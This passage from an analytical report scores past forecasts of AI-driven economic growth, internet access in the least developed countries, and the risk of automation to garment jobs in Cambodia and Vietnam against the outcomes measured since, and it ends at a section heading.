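McKinsey's analysts simulated how companies would adopt five types of AI: computer vision, language processing, virtual assistants, robotic process automation and advanced machine learning. In the average simulation, about 70% of companies had adopted at least one type by 2030, and fewer than half had fully absorbed all five. Most of the simulated economic gain came from machines doing work that people had done and from new products and services. The analysts then subtracted the costs of the transition.

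The forecast depends most on how fast companies adopt AI. In McKinsey's simulation, early adopters take business from rivals, which pushes those rivals to adopt AI too, so gains start slowly and then speed up. McKinsey expected AI's contribution to growth to be at least three times as large by 2030 as over the first five years. It forecast that AI would add 1.2 percentage points a year to growth, about twice the 0.6 points it cited for the spread of information technology in the 2000s.

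### What the forecasts implied for the years to 2026

A forecast for 2030 or 2035 implies something about the years before it. If AI raises output by a given percentage over a number of years, the average extra growth is:

**Extra growth per year** = (1 + gain)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

PwC's unrounded gain is 13.8% over the 13 years from 2017 to 2030. That gives about 1 point a year.

Accenture's forecast can be used to work backwards to when the boost had to begin. With growth of 4.6% instead of 2.6%, the US economy needs about 15.5 years to become 35% larger than it would otherwise have been, so the full boost would have had to begin around the middle of 2019. Accenture's figures for Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom also require about 16 years of the full boost.

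Estimating McKinsey's path requires one more assumption, that the contribution rose in a straight line. If it averaged 1.2 points over the 12 years and was three times as large in 2030 as its average for 2019 to 2023, it would average about 0.7 points a year from 2019 to 2023, then reach 1.4 in 2026 and 2.0 in 2030. Half of the total gain would arrive by the end of 2026. If the path curved upward instead, more of the gain would come later.

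| Forecast | Gain in output | Implied extra growth to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture, United States | 35% by 2035 | 2 points a year from about 2019 |
| PwC, world | 13.8% by 2030 | About 1 point a year on average |
| McKinsey, world | About 16% by 2030 | 0.7 points a year to 2023, rising to 1.4 in 2026 |

US growth has already fallen well short of the path Accenture forecast with AI. Output grew by about 2.4% a year from 2019 to 2024, below even the 2.6% that Accenture expected without AI. Accenture's AI forecast was off by 2.2 points a year and its no-AI baseline by 0.2, which gives a skill score of 1 − 2.2/0.2, or −10. The baseline happened to be very accurate, which makes the score look worse, but an error of more than two points a year is still large.

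Purdy and Daugherty could answer that they compared two outcomes for 2035, because new technology takes time to affect the economy, and did not forecast the years in between. This is a better defence of their growth rate than of their 35% figure, because if AI had added nothing by the end of 2026, the US economy would have to grow by about 6% a year until 2035 to reach the forecast level.

PwC started from world output of $75 trillion in 2016 and expected $114 trillion in 2030 without AI, or 3.0% growth a year. With AI, it expected 4.0%. World output grew by about 2.7% a year from 2016 to 2024, including the pandemic. PwC warned that its results "may not be directly reflected in future economic growth figures", because trade policy, financial crises and other forces could hide them. The warning is reasonable, but it makes the $15.7 trillion gain from AI a scenario rather than a forecast,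 and PwC's press release left the warning out of its headline.

### Measured productivity

Output per hour worked is a better test than total output because it leaves out growth that comes from more people working. PwC's forecast can be checked before 2030 because PwC expected North America's productivity gains from AI to peak around 2025. It put those gains at 6.7% of output in 2030. If the 2025 peak was at least that high, AI should have added about 0.8 points a year to productivity growth between 2017 and 2025.

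| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | About 2.1% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to late 2025 | 2.2% |
| Early 2023 to third quarter of 2025 | 2.7% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity growth has risen by 0.7 percentage points compared with the 2010s, close to what PwC implied, but by only 0.1 points compared with the average since 1947. PwC built its baseline from long-run historical trends, so the longer comparison is nearer to its own method, and it shows almost none of the forecast gain. Choosing the 2010s as the baseline after seeing the data could make the forecast look successful.

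The faster productivity growth since 2023 looks more promising, but it began within weeks of ChatGPT's release, before many firms could have reorganised their work around it. Batten calculated the 2.7% rate in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* and described it as well above trend. The latest yearly figure, 2.1%, only matches the long-run average.

Productivity growth in a single quarter is almost useless for scoring these forecasts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 4.9%, while Quartz (2026) reported 0.3% for the first quarter of 2026. Growth over the whole year to the third quarter of 2025 was 1.9%.

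In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of average productivity growth in the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%, mainly because people had worked fewer hours than it first estimated. The 0.2-point revision is as large as the yearly boost in Accenture's more conventional calculation, in which AI raises only TFP. An effect of that size could therefore appear or disappear when the data are revised.

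Even a clear acceleration in productivity growth would not show how much AI contributed. Productivity also rises when firms invest in ordinary equipment, when low-paid workers lose their jobs in a recession, or when people move to better employers. It falls when the reverse happens, which could hide a large contribution from AI. To isolate AI's contribution, economists would have to know how fast productivity would have grown without it, and no statistic measures that.

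### Data centres and the gains from using them

The three firms forecast the gains from businesses using AI to produce more or better goods. Separately, building a data centre adds to GDP in the year of construction, whether or not anyone later does useful work with it. If a US company spends $10 billion on one, including $6 billion on imported chips, statisticians count the $10 billion as investment and subtract the $6 billion as imports, so the project adds $4 billion to US output.

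Output per hour removes only some of this effect, because construction adds hours as well as output. A finished data centre also gives the economy more capital per worker, which raises output per hour even if the technology is no better than what came before. TFP is the better measure because economists calculate it by subtracting the contribution of capital. However, it is available later, is harder to estimate, and still includes improvements that don't come from AI.

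The building boom offers a separate test of PwC's model, which counts computer hardware as AI. If the boom raised the US stock of this technology by 20% per worker, PwC's elasticity of 0.51 would imply about 10% higher productivity, or nearly five years of normal growth. Someone scoring the forecast could look up the stock and check that link without waiting for 2030.

### How many companies use AI

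It is unclear whether McKinsey's forecast that 70% of companies would use AI by 2030 has already come true, because survey estimates of current use vary widely. In McKinsey's own 2025 survey, 88% of respondents said that their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function, which would mean the forecast came true years early. In the same year Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU firms with ten or more employees used AI. The US Census Bureau's figure was just under 10% in the autumn.

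The wording of the Census Bureau's survey greatly affected its measure of AI use. The Bureau had asked businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, which left out firms that used a chatbot only for marketing or accounts. When it widened the question to any business function at the end of 2025, the share of businesses reporting AI use rose to about 18%. Much of that increase came from the new wording, since few firms could have started using AI in so short a time.

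Sampling probably explains more of the remaining gap. Official surveys draw firms from business registers, and most firms are small. McKinsey's survey had nearly 2,000 respondents, almost four in ten of them at companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue. Eurostat found AI in use at 17% of small firms and 55% of large ones, so a sample with many large companies would show much higher use even with identical questions. People who already use AI may also be more willing to answer a survey about it.

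Official surveys are better for scoring a forecast about the share of companies using AI, because they cover companies in general. Eurostat's figure rose by about 6.5 percentage points between 2024 and 2025. At that pace it would reach a little over 50% in 2030, so adoption would have to speed up to reach the 70% McKinsey forecast. The share of workers or sales at firms using AI would be more useful for predicting effects on output, and it would be higher because large firms adopt sooner.

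### Whether a late curve can fail

If growth figures so far are disappointing, McKinsey can fairly say that it predicted a slow start. Earlier technologies also took years to show up in productivity statistics, and firms have to buy the tools, retrain staff and reorganise work before they see much benefit. But a forecast that puts most of the gains at the end is consistent with almost any result before then. If, in 2030, McKinsey moved its date to 2035, as Gartner moved its turning point for jobs, the forecast would become impossible to refute.

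This defence is weaker for PwC, because its timing looks wrong even if its forecast total later proves right. In its main scenario, adoption picked up around 2021 or 2022 and productivity gains levelled off after about 2025, but official surveys found few firms using AI until 2025. PwC's definition of AI was, however, broader than the one used in the surveys.

These observations would help to settle the matter by 2030:

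- **World growth.** On the straight-line version of McKinsey's path, AI adds about 0.9 points a year from 2019 to 2026 and 1.8 points from 2027 to 2030. World growth should therefore speed up by almost a full point. If AI had added nothing so far, it would need to add about 3.6 points a year.
- **US output per hour.** Several years of growth at 3% or more would be hard to explain without AI. An average near 2% would leave the forecasts relying on some other force that cancelled the gains.
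- **Differences between industries.** If AI is responsible, productivity should rise fastest where firms use it most, after allowing for earlier trends and for the industries that build data centres.
- **Official company surveys.** A share near 70%, with the question unchanged, would confirm McKinsey's adoption forecast.

PwC's report excluded any technology that nobody had yet conceived of in 2017, when the generative AI that firms have bought since 2022 was at most partly foreseen. If that technology raises world output by 14% in 2030, PwC's forecast will be correct for reasons that its model left out.

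## Scoring the forecasts of internet access

Forecasts of internet access are easier to score than forecasts of jobs or growth, because one agency measures the quantity they predicted and a scorer doesn't have to work out what caused the change. Every year the UN agency ITU estimates the share of people who have been online in the past three months. The difficulties are that organisations meant different things by "access" and that ITU keeps revising its figures.

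### What "universal access" meant

The UN's target 9.c, adopted in 2015, commits countries to "strive to provide universal and affordable access to the Internet" in the least developed countries (LDCs) by 2020, but it sets no numerical goal. According to ITU's *ICTs, LDCs and the SDGs* (2018), the official measure of progress is the share of people who live within range of a mobile signal, whether or not they own a phone.

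The Alliance for Affordable Internet's *Affordability Report 2015/16* (2016) instead treated access as universal when 90% of people were online. ITU now uses 95% because some people may never want to connect (*Almost three-quarters of the population are online*, 2025).

| Definition | Threshold | LDCs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Official UN indicator | Share of people within range of a mobile network | 88% for 3G or better |
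| Alliance for Affordable Internet | 90% of people online | 34% |
| ITU's current convention | 95% of people online | 34% |

The target itself gave no figure for "affordable", but the UN Broadband Commission had called broadband affordable if 500 megabytes of mobile data a month cost no more than 5% of average income. The Commission later lowered the limit to 2%, the level the Alliance had campaigned for in 2016.

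The least developed countries (LDCs) missed the target by every definition. ITU (2021) found that only two had met it and that 26, more than half of the group, were still far off. In 2025, 12% of people in the LDCs still lived out of range of mobile broadband.

### How the forecasters got their numbers

The Alliance forecast that 16% of people in the LDCs would be online in 2020. It credited the figure to ITU, which had assumed that growth would continue at current rates, so this forecast and ITU's 2018 forecast are not independent.

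The Alliance itself calculated the 2042 date for universal access in the LDCs. Its staff estimated how long each of 14 LDCs would need to reach 90%, based on that country's trend over the previous 15 years. The estimates ranged from 15 years for Nepal to 40 for Sierra Leone and averaged 27, which added to 2015 gives 2042. By the Alliance's figures, half of the 14 countries would still be below 90% in that year. The calculation did not include the other 34 LDCs.

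The Alliance didn't say what shape of trend it had fitted, so nobody can repeat its calculation. In the current data, the share of people online in the LDCs rose from 0.1% in 2000 to 10.5% in 2015. Reaching 90% would have taken about 114 more years if the share had kept rising by the same number of percentage points each year, but about seven if it had kept growing by the same percentage. The Alliance's answer of 27 years implies a curve between the two.

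ITU explained its 2018 method better. For mobile coverage, prices, secondary school enrolment and internet use, it fitted a straight line to past figures and read off the line's value for 2020. It used least squares, which chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared gaps from the past figures. ITU noted that the results were not its official projections. The summary said only that fewer than one in four people in the LDCs would be online. *ICTs, LDCs and the SDGs* (Gray, 2017), a set of slides that Gray, an ITU official, had shown to ministers three months earlier, gave the exact value of 23%.

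### The scores for 2020

The outcomes for the LDCs come from FRED's *Internet users for Least Developed Countries*, a data service's copy of the World Bank series, last updated in September 2024, which puts the share online at 25.3% in 2020. For the world, ITU's *Statistics* gives 60%. The "no change" baseline for the world is the 2015 figure of 43%, from *ITU Publishes ICT Facts and Figures* (2015) on infoDOCKET, a news site for librarians, which took it from ITU's statistics at the time.

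| Forecast of people online in 2020 | Forecast | Outcome | Error (points) | Starting year | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDCs (Alliance, from ITU, 2016) | 16% | 25.3% | −9.3 | 10.5% (2015) | 0.37 |
| World (Alliance, 2016) | 53% | 60% | −7 | 43% (2015) | 0.59 |
| LDCs (ITU, 2017–18) | 23% | 25.3% | −2.3 | 14.0% (2016) | 0.79 |

All three forecasts were too low, but all three were more accurate than a forecast of no change. ITU's second forecast for the LDCs was much better than its first, as expected with a horizon of about three years instead of five. Its published wording, "fewer than one out of four", was wrong by a third of a percentage point, which is too little to matter.

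"No change" is a weak baseline, though, because everyone expected more people to come online. The past trend is a fairer one. The share online in the LDCs rose by 7.4 points between 2010 and 2015, and the same rise again would have brought it to 18.0% in 2020. Against that baseline, the 16% forecast has a skill score of −0.27. Extending the 9.4-point rise between 2012 and 2016 gives 23.4% for 2020, and ITU's 23% forecast has a skill score of −0.21 against that. The comparison is slightly unfair to the forecasters because these baselines use revised data that nobody had at the time. Still, a forecast made by extending a trend would be expected to do about as well as the trend, as happened here.

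The Alliance's campaign for faster reform is unlikely to explain why its 16% forecast was too low. The LDCs passed 16% in 2017, less than two years after the report came out, and 2016 alone added 3.5 points. For the campaign to have caused this, governments would have had to read the report, change their policies and bring tens of millions of people online almost at once.

The pandemic doesn't excuse much of the error either. *Measuring digital development* (2023), an ITU report on the least developed countries, found that COVID-19 had not boosted internet use there, although growth had typically doubled in more advanced economies. The pandemic probably explains part of the seven-point error for the world as a whole. But *Measuring digital development* (2025) reports that the number of users grew by nearly 45% between 2019 and 2025, to 6 billion, which implies at least 4.1 billion users in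 2019, or about 53% of the world. The world had therefore reached the Alliance's figure for 2020 before the pandemic began.

By the same calculation, ITU's January 2018 forecast that half the world would be online by the end of 2019 was correct, and the share was a few percentage points above half. Cisco forecast in its 2017 Visual Networking Index that 58% of the world would be online by 2021, but ITU's current estimate for 2020 is already above that. Cisco's forecast was too low, like the campaigners', although a company that sells network equipment might be expected to overestimate demand for it.

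### The forecast in ITU's headline

ITU gave its forecast of internet use much less prominence than its forecasts of coverage and price. It announced the study under the title *Least Developed Countries on track to achieve SDG 9.c* (2018) because it expected mobile broadband to cover 97% of people in the LDCs by 2020, at relatively affordable prices.

Coverage reached 76%, according to ITU's *Key takeaways* on the least developed countries, so the forecast was 21 points too high. The "no change" baseline, which is the 2016 figure of 61%, was 15 points too low, so the skill score is 1 − 21/15, or −0.4. Five years after the deadline, coverage was 88%, still below the forecast.

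The same method had come within about two points for internet use. It was less accurate for coverage because coverage started from a higher level, 61%. Operators build first in towns, where many customers live near each mast, so the people still to be reached were in the countryside, where each new mast serves fewer customers. ITU's straight line assumed that coverage would keep growing at the same rate, and it would pass 100% if continued for one more year.

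The price line has the same fault. Gray's chart shows the price of mobile broadband in the LDCs falling from 12.0% of average income in 2016 to 2.7% in 2020. At that rate, about 2.3 percentage points a year, the price would have dropped below zero in 2022.

Nobody can score the 2.7% forecast exactly, because ITU changed the data package it priced. The forecast was for 500 megabytes a month, but ITU's figure for 2020, 13.9% of income, was for 1.5 gigabytes. For 2022 ITU priced 2 gigabytes, which cost a median of 5.9% of income. That was four times the data in the forecast, so the price of a given amount had fallen a long way. Even so, the 2022 package cost less than 5% of income in only 18 of the 46 LDCs, though ITU had expected the average to be below 5% by 2020.

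ITU used the same method to make one good forecast and at least one bad one, and it put the bad one in the headline.

### The targets for 2025

ITU estimated that 74% of people worldwide and 34% of people in the LDCs were online in 2025, each one point short of the Broadband Commission's targets of 75% and 35%. ITU no longer highlights a figure for developing countries, but its other estimates allow a rough calculation. It estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, 96% of them in low- and middle-income countries. Those countries have about 6.8 billion people, so about 69% were online. They don't exactly match the group of developing countries, but the 65% target for that group was very probably met.

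The 35% target was for the least developed countries (LDCs), a group that includes some countries somewhat richer than the low-income countries, such as Bangladesh and Cambodia. Internet access in low-income countries was only 23% in 2025, but this does not show that the world missed the target by 12 points.

### How revisions turn misses into hits

Whether the two one-point misses count as misses depends on which edition of the ITU data is used. ITU revises its past estimates in each new edition, and some revisions are much larger than one point.

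| Estimate | First published | Later edition |
|---|---|---|
| People online worldwide, 2024 | 5.5 billion | 5.8 billion |
| People online worldwide, 2025 | 6.0 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Share of people in the LDCs online, 2022 | 36% | 30.7% |

Suppose someone had forecast that at least 70% of the world would be online in 2024. The first estimate for that year was 5.5 billion people, or about 67%, so the forecast would have failed. The estimate for the same year was revised in a later edition to 5.8 billion, or 71%, which would have made the forecast correct.

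On the figures published so far, the world missed the Broadband Commission's target of 75% of people online by 2025, but a later edition of ITU's statistics could easily reverse that. In its statistics for 2026, ITU raised its estimate for 2025 to 6.1 billion people, which still rounds to 74%. Reaching 75% would have taken roughly 6.2 billion, so the shortfall is about 100 million at most. ITU's estimate for 2024 changed by 300 million in a single revision.

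A revised estimate has already reversed the result for the LDC target once. In March 2023 ITU estimated that 36% of people in the LDCs had been online in 2022, so the 35% target appeared to have been met three years early. By September 2024 ITU had revised the 2022 figure to 30.7%, and the 2025 edition gave 34% for 2025. Comparing the 2023 and 2025 editions directly would suggest that internet use in the LDCs fell by two points in three years, but the later series shows it rising every year.

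ITU may revise the 34% for LDCs again. It put internet use in low-income countries at 23% in its 2025 edition and 32% in its 2026 edition. These countries have been gaining far less than nine points a year, so most of the jump probably comes from new data or from countries moving between income groups. Many low-income countries are also LDCs, so the LDC figure may well rise too, and one more point would meet the target.

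Revisions also affect the scores for 2020. At the end of that year, ITU's latest figure for the LDCs was 19%, as reported in infoDOCKET's *New Report/Data From ITU* (2020). Against that figure, the 16% forecast would have looked nearly right and the 23% forecast too high. The following year ITU estimated 25% for 2020, and that estimate has hardly changed since.

Starting figures also get revised. Gray's chart shows 8% of people in the LDCs online in 2013, but the current series shows 5.8%. ITU forecast a rise of 15 points from 2013 to 2020, and the actual rise was 19.5. Its forecast for 2020 was only 2.3 points too low because its starting figure was about two points too high. A least-squares line through today's figures for 2013 to 2016 gives 24.4% for 2020, less than a point from the outcome, so ITU's data were a bigger problem than its method.

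### Whether 2042 is still plausible

The Alliance's date for universal access in the LDCs, 2042, is 16 years away, but progress toward it can already be measured. From 2015 to 2025 the share of people online rose from 10.5% to about 34%, or 2.3 points a year. To reach 90% in 2042, it would have to rise by 3.3 points a year. At the pace of the past decade, it would reach 90% around 2049.

The Alliance's figure of 16% for 2020 was too pessimistic, while its date of 2042 for reaching 90% now looks somewhat optimistic. The two forecasts were always hard to reconcile, because rising from 16% in 2020 to 90% in 2042 requires 3.4 points a year, about three times the pace that the 16% implied for the years before 2020. A reader who saw both in one sentence could not have known that they came from different organisations using different methods.

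The pace may also change. ITU found that the number of internet users in the LDCs grew by 7.4% in 2025, compared with 13% to 17% a year between 2019 and 2022, and those earlier rates were already lower than in the 2010s. Percentage growth nearly always slows as the share gets larger, so the outcome in 2042 depends more on whether the LDCs keep adding two or three percentage points a year as they approach the people who are hardest to reach. The record for coverage suggests that they may not.

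### Why trends worked better here than for jobs

ITU's forecast of internet use scored 0.79 against a baseline that assumed no change. Executives surveyed by the World Economic Forum did worse than the same kind of baseline when they forecast how much work machines would do. The difference has several causes, and forecasting skill accounts for a small part of it.

People who start using the internet seldom stop, so each year's figure builds on the last and keeps rising. Net job change can switch between gain and loss from one year to the next. ITU was also extending a fifteen-year trend, while the job forecasters had to guess how fast employers would adopt machines that most of them hadn't bought yet.

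Timing also helped the straight-line forecast. The spread of a technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again when few people are left without it. From 2013 to 2022 the LDCs were on the steep part, where the curve is close to a straight line. The same line would have been a bad forecast in 2005, when under 1% of their people were online, and will be again once most are.

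Another reason the forecasts matched the outcome is that the outcome is partly a forecast itself. Many poor countries rarely run household surveys of internet use. According to the World Bank's *Indicator* notes on the series, ITU fills in the missing years with regression models, values borrowed from similar countries, and time-series forecasts. The director of ITU's development bureau warned in 2023 that a significant portion of the figures for the least developed countries were ITU's own estimates. When a trend forecast is scored against a figure also produced by extending a trend, some of the agreement comes from the shared method. A stricter test would use only countries with a survey near the start and another near the end.

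### What the share online leaves out

Even an accurate figure for internet use gives little information about the kind of access people have. The largest omission is the share of people who could connect but don't, which is calculated by subtracting the share of people online from the share who live within range of mobile broadband.

| LDCs | Within range of mobile broadband | Online | In range but offline |
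|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 61% | 14% | 47% |
| 2020 | 76% | 25% | 51% |
| 2025 | 88% | 34% | 54% |

Coverage grew by 27 points in nine years and use by 20, so the gap between them widened. More than half of the people in the LDCs now live near a working network but don't use it. The official indicator for target 9.c counts all of them as having access.

Sources disagree about why people stay offline. In 2016 the Alliance argued that the vast majority of people without the internet couldn't afford it. It calculated that 69% of people in the LDCs it studied could not afford 500 megabytes a month, and that no country in its study had met the 5% threshold for people living in poverty. ITU's surveys found that other barriers were more common than cost. In Zambia in 2015, 54% of people named skills as the barrier, while 15% named the cost of equipment and 14% the cost of service. In a survey of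 eight LDCs in 2017 and 2018, 78% of people who were offline said the main reason was that they didn't know what the internet was.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. People who don't know what the internet is won't name cost as their reason for being offline, even if they couldn't afford it, so surveys of reasons will understate cost. According to ITU, the price of a phone keeps people from getting online, while the price of data limits how much they use once they are. If that is right, cheaper data alone would do more to increase data use among people already online than to increase the share of people online.

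The price measures divide the cost of data by average income, which in an unequal country is far above what most people earn. The Alliance found that in South Africa, data that cost about 1.5% of average income cost almost half the population between 7% and 15% of their income. Progress on price may also have stalled. The median price in the LDCs was 5.9% of average income in 2022 and 6.1% in 2026, compared with 1.2% for the world, though the countries with data may differ between the two years.

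Internet use varied so widely within the LDCs that a single percentage for the group describes very few of its members. Estimates at the time put 43% of men and 30% of women online in 2022, and 52% of people in towns compared with 28% in the countryside. National figures for 2021 ranged from 6% in Burundi to 86% in Bhutan.

Connection quality differs as much as price. In 2022 only a third of rural people in the LDCs lived within range of 4G, and 42% had nothing faster than 3G. In 2026 the average mobile broadband subscription in low-income countries used 3.4 gigabytes a month, compared with 20 in high-income countries. A person who checks messages a few times a month on a relative's old phone counts as one internet user, the same as a person who works online all day.

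## Scoring the forecasts for workers and AI use in low-income countries

Slow adoption of technology keeps many people in poor countries offline, but it was also expected to protect their jobs from automation. In 2016 the World Bank published two estimates of how many jobs in developing countries machines could do, one that allowed for slow adoption and a higher one that ignored it. The higher estimate became famous. The same year the International Labour Organization (ILO) put 56% of salaried jobs in five South-East Asian countries at high risk of automation and singled out garment workers. Ten years later, Cambodia and Vietnam have more garment workers, and India and the Philippines have more people in outsourced office work.

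### Two-thirds of jobs, and the smaller number next to it

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016* took the Oxford ratings of how easily machines could do each occupation and weighted them by the number of people who did that work in each country. It concluded that, from a technological standpoint, two-thirds of all jobs in the developing world were "susceptible to automation". The World Bank explained that the share was lower in rich countries because many such jobs had already disappeared there.

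The World Bank's two-thirds and Frey and Osborne's 47% for the United States probably measure different things, though readers compared them. Frey and Osborne's figure is the share of jobs above their cut-off. The World Bank's appears to be an average, since its note describes the ratings themselves as weighted by employment. On that measure the US figure is at least 52%, so the gap between poor countries and the United States is smaller than it looks.

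The ratings also come from descriptions of American jobs. A farm worker in Iowa drives machinery across large, level fields, while one in the Ethiopian highlands may work a small, steep plot with oxen. Both get the same rating if statisticians give them the same occupation code. The ratings could be too high or too low as a result, but the error affects a large share of the workforce in countries where most people farm.

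The World Bank's adjusted estimate starts from the same ratings and lowers them for countries that have been slow to adopt technology. The Bank's economists used research by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who had measured how many years different technologies took to reach each country over the past two centuries. If tractors, telephones and computers all reached a country late, the economists assumed that automation would be late too.

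The chart's title attributes the lower figures to low wages and slow adoption, but the note under it mentions only adoption lags. Wages therefore affect the figures only to the extent that they delayed earlier technologies. Their actual effect could be much larger. Cambodian garment and footwear workers earned an average of $195 a month in 2016, or about $2,300 a year, while an American on the federal minimum wage earned about $15,000 for a full year's work. A machine that replaces one worker would therefore break even at a yearly cost more than six times as high in the United States as in Cambodia.

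Comin and Mestieri found that the delay before new technologies arrive in poor countries had been shrinking, while the gap between rich and poor countries in how widely people use them after they arrive had been growing. An adjustment based only on delays leaves out the growing gap, so it could give too early a date for widespread automation in a country that gets its first robots quickly but never buys many.

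Neither estimate has a time frame, so neither is a forecast, but people quoted them as forecasts. In an October 2016 speech, Jim Yong Kim, then the World Bank's president, said research had predicted that automation threatened 69% of jobs in India, 77% in China and 85% in Ethiopia, which are the unadjusted figures. Brookings' *Jobs and Automation*, a one-page summary for Africa from a Washington think tank, was more careful. It opened with the two-thirds figure but printed the two estimates side by side and explained that slow adoption made most of these jobs safer in the short term.

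The World Bank made one claim about timing. It expected larger disruptions in richer economies in the near future and slower ones where wages were low. A scorer can test whether disruption followed that order and check whether the jobs the forecasters named have begun to disappear.

### Garment workers in Cambodia and Vietnam

The ILO's 2016 study covered Cambodia, Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam, and its researchers also used the Oxford ratings. They estimated that about 56% of salaried employment was at high risk of displacement "in the next couple of decades", according to UN News' *As robotics advance in South-East Asia, investment needed to build skilled workforce* (2016). Headlines shortened this to 56% of jobs, though many people in the region work for themselves or on family farms. They also usually left out the researchers' statement that mass displacement was not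 imminent.

Their figures for garment, textile and footwear workers were much higher: 88% at high risk in Cambodia, 86% in Vietnam and 64% in Indonesia. More than nine million people in the region worked in these industries, most of them women. The researchers feared that cheap automation would let companies move production back to Europe and the United States and so reduce the region's exports.

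Half of the 20-year forecast period, 2016 to 2036, has passed. If every high-risk job disappeared at an even pace, as in the headline reading of the forecast, Cambodia would have lost about 44% of its garment jobs by now and Vietnam 43%. The table compares that path with the available counts.

| | Workers in 2016 | Headline path for 2026 | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia | 605,000 | 340,000 | 1.1 to 1.2 million |
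| Vietnam | 3.47 million | 2.0 million | 5.4 million |

The latest employment counts are far above the path implied by the headline forecast. The early and late figures cover different groups of workers, so they don't show that employment grew by 80% in Cambodia or 56% in Vietnam.

Cambodia's 2016 figure, from the ILO's *Cambodian Garment and Footwear Sector Bulletin* (2017), covers only exporting factories registered with the Ministry of Commerce. It leaves out subcontractors, some of which operated from private homes and moved often. The latest counts, from the labour ministry, include textile and travel goods factories. Xinhua's *Cambodia's garment, shoe, travel goods exports hit 14.4 bln USD in Jan.-Oct* (2026) gives roughly 1.1 million workers in more than 1,800 factories and branches, while the Cambodian news outlet Kampuchea Thmey (2026) reported about 1.2 million in 2,000 enterprises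 as of May.

A scorer can estimate how much of the growth is real by making the 2016 figure broader. Cambodia's 2012 labour force survey found 748,900 people working in garments, textiles, footwear and bags, according to Huynh (2017), in *Developing Asia's garment and footwear industry*. The register had 447,900 garment and footwear workers that year, so the full sector was about 1.67 times as large. If the same ratio held in 2016, the sector had about a million workers:

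605,000 × 1.67 ≈ 1.01 million

On that basis employment has grown by only 9% to 19% in ten years. That estimate is probably too low, because the survey also counted people who sewed at home or were self-employed, whom a count of factory workers would miss. But subcontracting seems to have grown between 2012 and 2016, which would make the true 2016 figure higher and the growth smaller. Employment has probably risen, though by an uncertain amount, and has not fallen by anything like 44%.

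#### The false alarm of 2016

In 2016, Cambodia's garment and footwear exports rose by 7.2% while employment in registered factories fell by 2.9%, from 622,943 to 605,129. Automation would produce this pattern, so after a year the forecast might have seemed to be coming true.

The ILO examined five other or partial explanations:

- **Wrong export figures.** It rejected this, because import figures from the European Union and the United States roughly matched Cambodia's.
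- **Wrong employment figures.** These explained an unknown part of the fall. Early in 2016 the ministry had discovered that some factories on its register had already closed, and it reclassified them.
- **Higher prices.** Prices were nearly flat in Europe and had fallen slightly in the United States.
- **Higher productivity.** Output per worker rose by an estimated 9.3% in 2016, after falling by 3.4% a year from 2012 to 2015.
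- **More subcontracting.** The number of factories on the social security fund's list but not on the ministry's rose from 106 to 244 in a year.

The ILO concluded that productivity and subcontracting were the main causes of the apparent loss of jobs. Some factories reported buying new equipment, so machines may have played a part, but others had improved their processes or raised production targets. Much of the apparent loss was probably work moving to factories that the register didn't cover.

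The latest figures show a similar pattern. Exports grew by 7.4% in the first ten months of 2026, according to Xinhua, but the number of workers was about the same as the 1.11 million Chea had reported for the sector the year before in *Garment Factories Increase to Over 1,800*. A scorer would need to repeat the checks before attributing the flat employment to machines.

#### Vietnam and its neighbours

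For Vietnam, it is unclear whether the recent figure covers the same industries as the 2016 one. *Vietnam's textile and garment industry in need of reformed development model* (Le, 2026) gives 5.4 million workers in the country's "three largest labor-intensive export industries". These may be textiles, garments and footwear, the same industries as in Huynh's figure of 3.47 million for 2016. However, Le's three industries export $86 billion, of which textiles and garments account for $46 billion, and the remaining $40 billion looks too large for footwear alone. The three may instead be textiles and garments, footwear, and wood products. Even so, employment in textiles, garments and footwear could have fallen since 2016 only if the additional industry had more than 1.9 million workers.

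Earlier trends also matter when scoring the forecast. Between 2013 and 2016, garment employment grew by 9.7% a year in Vietnam, shrank by 4.3% a year in the Philippines and barely changed in Indonesia. Finding fewer Philippine garment workers today would therefore be only weak evidence for the forecast, since extending the earlier trend would have led to the same prediction.

Regional totals are also a poor shortcut for scoring the forecasts. Huynh counted 43 million garment, textile and footwear workers in 12 Asian countries. Just Style's *Garment makers in Asia face challenges as industry evolves* cites a later ILO review's count of some 60 million workers in the Asian garment industry. Most of the difference may come from coverage, since Huynh's total for China included only public urban employers.

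#### The jobs that were supposed to go home

The ILO's researchers predicted how the losses would happen, which makes their forecast easier to test than a percentage alone. If automated factories in rich countries were replacing Asian ones, Asian exports should have weakened. But Cambodia exported $11.4 billion of garments and footwear in the first ten months of 2025, up from $7.3 billion in all of 2016. According to Le, Vietnam's textile and garment industry now has the largest share of the US market.

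The best-known attempt to bring production home failed. Adidas opened highly automated "Speedfactories" in Germany and the United States, then announced in 2019 that it would close both and use the technology at its suppliers in China and Vietnam. Adidas makes most of its shoes in Asia, where its suppliers already have skilled workers.

The ILO's researchers have a reasonable defence, because they estimated exposure and warned that displacement was not imminent. Orders moving out of China, where wages had risen, could also have hidden losses from automation, since a factory that needs fewer workers per shirt will still hire if it gets enough new orders. The 88% figure is harder to defend as a guide for policy, because a Cambodian official who took it as a forecast would have prepared for a collapse in the decade when the industry was expanding.

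The concern in Vietnam's textile industry is now a shortage of workers. Le expects the supply of labour to tighten, perhaps by 5% a year, and recommends automation partly to pay workers more and keep them. Exports per textile worker in Vietnam are about half of China's, so there is plenty of room to automate. If employment falls over the next ten years, anyone scoring the forecasts will have to determine whether robots replaced workers or factories bought robots because they couldn't find workers.

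The record so far favours the World Bank's adjusted estimate over its unadjusted figure of two-thirds, because jobs that machines could supposedly do have survived where labour is cheap. It can't confirm the size of the adjustment, since demand for clothes could have produced the same job growth even if the Bank was wrong about the delays in adopting technology.

### Outsourcing in India and the Philippines

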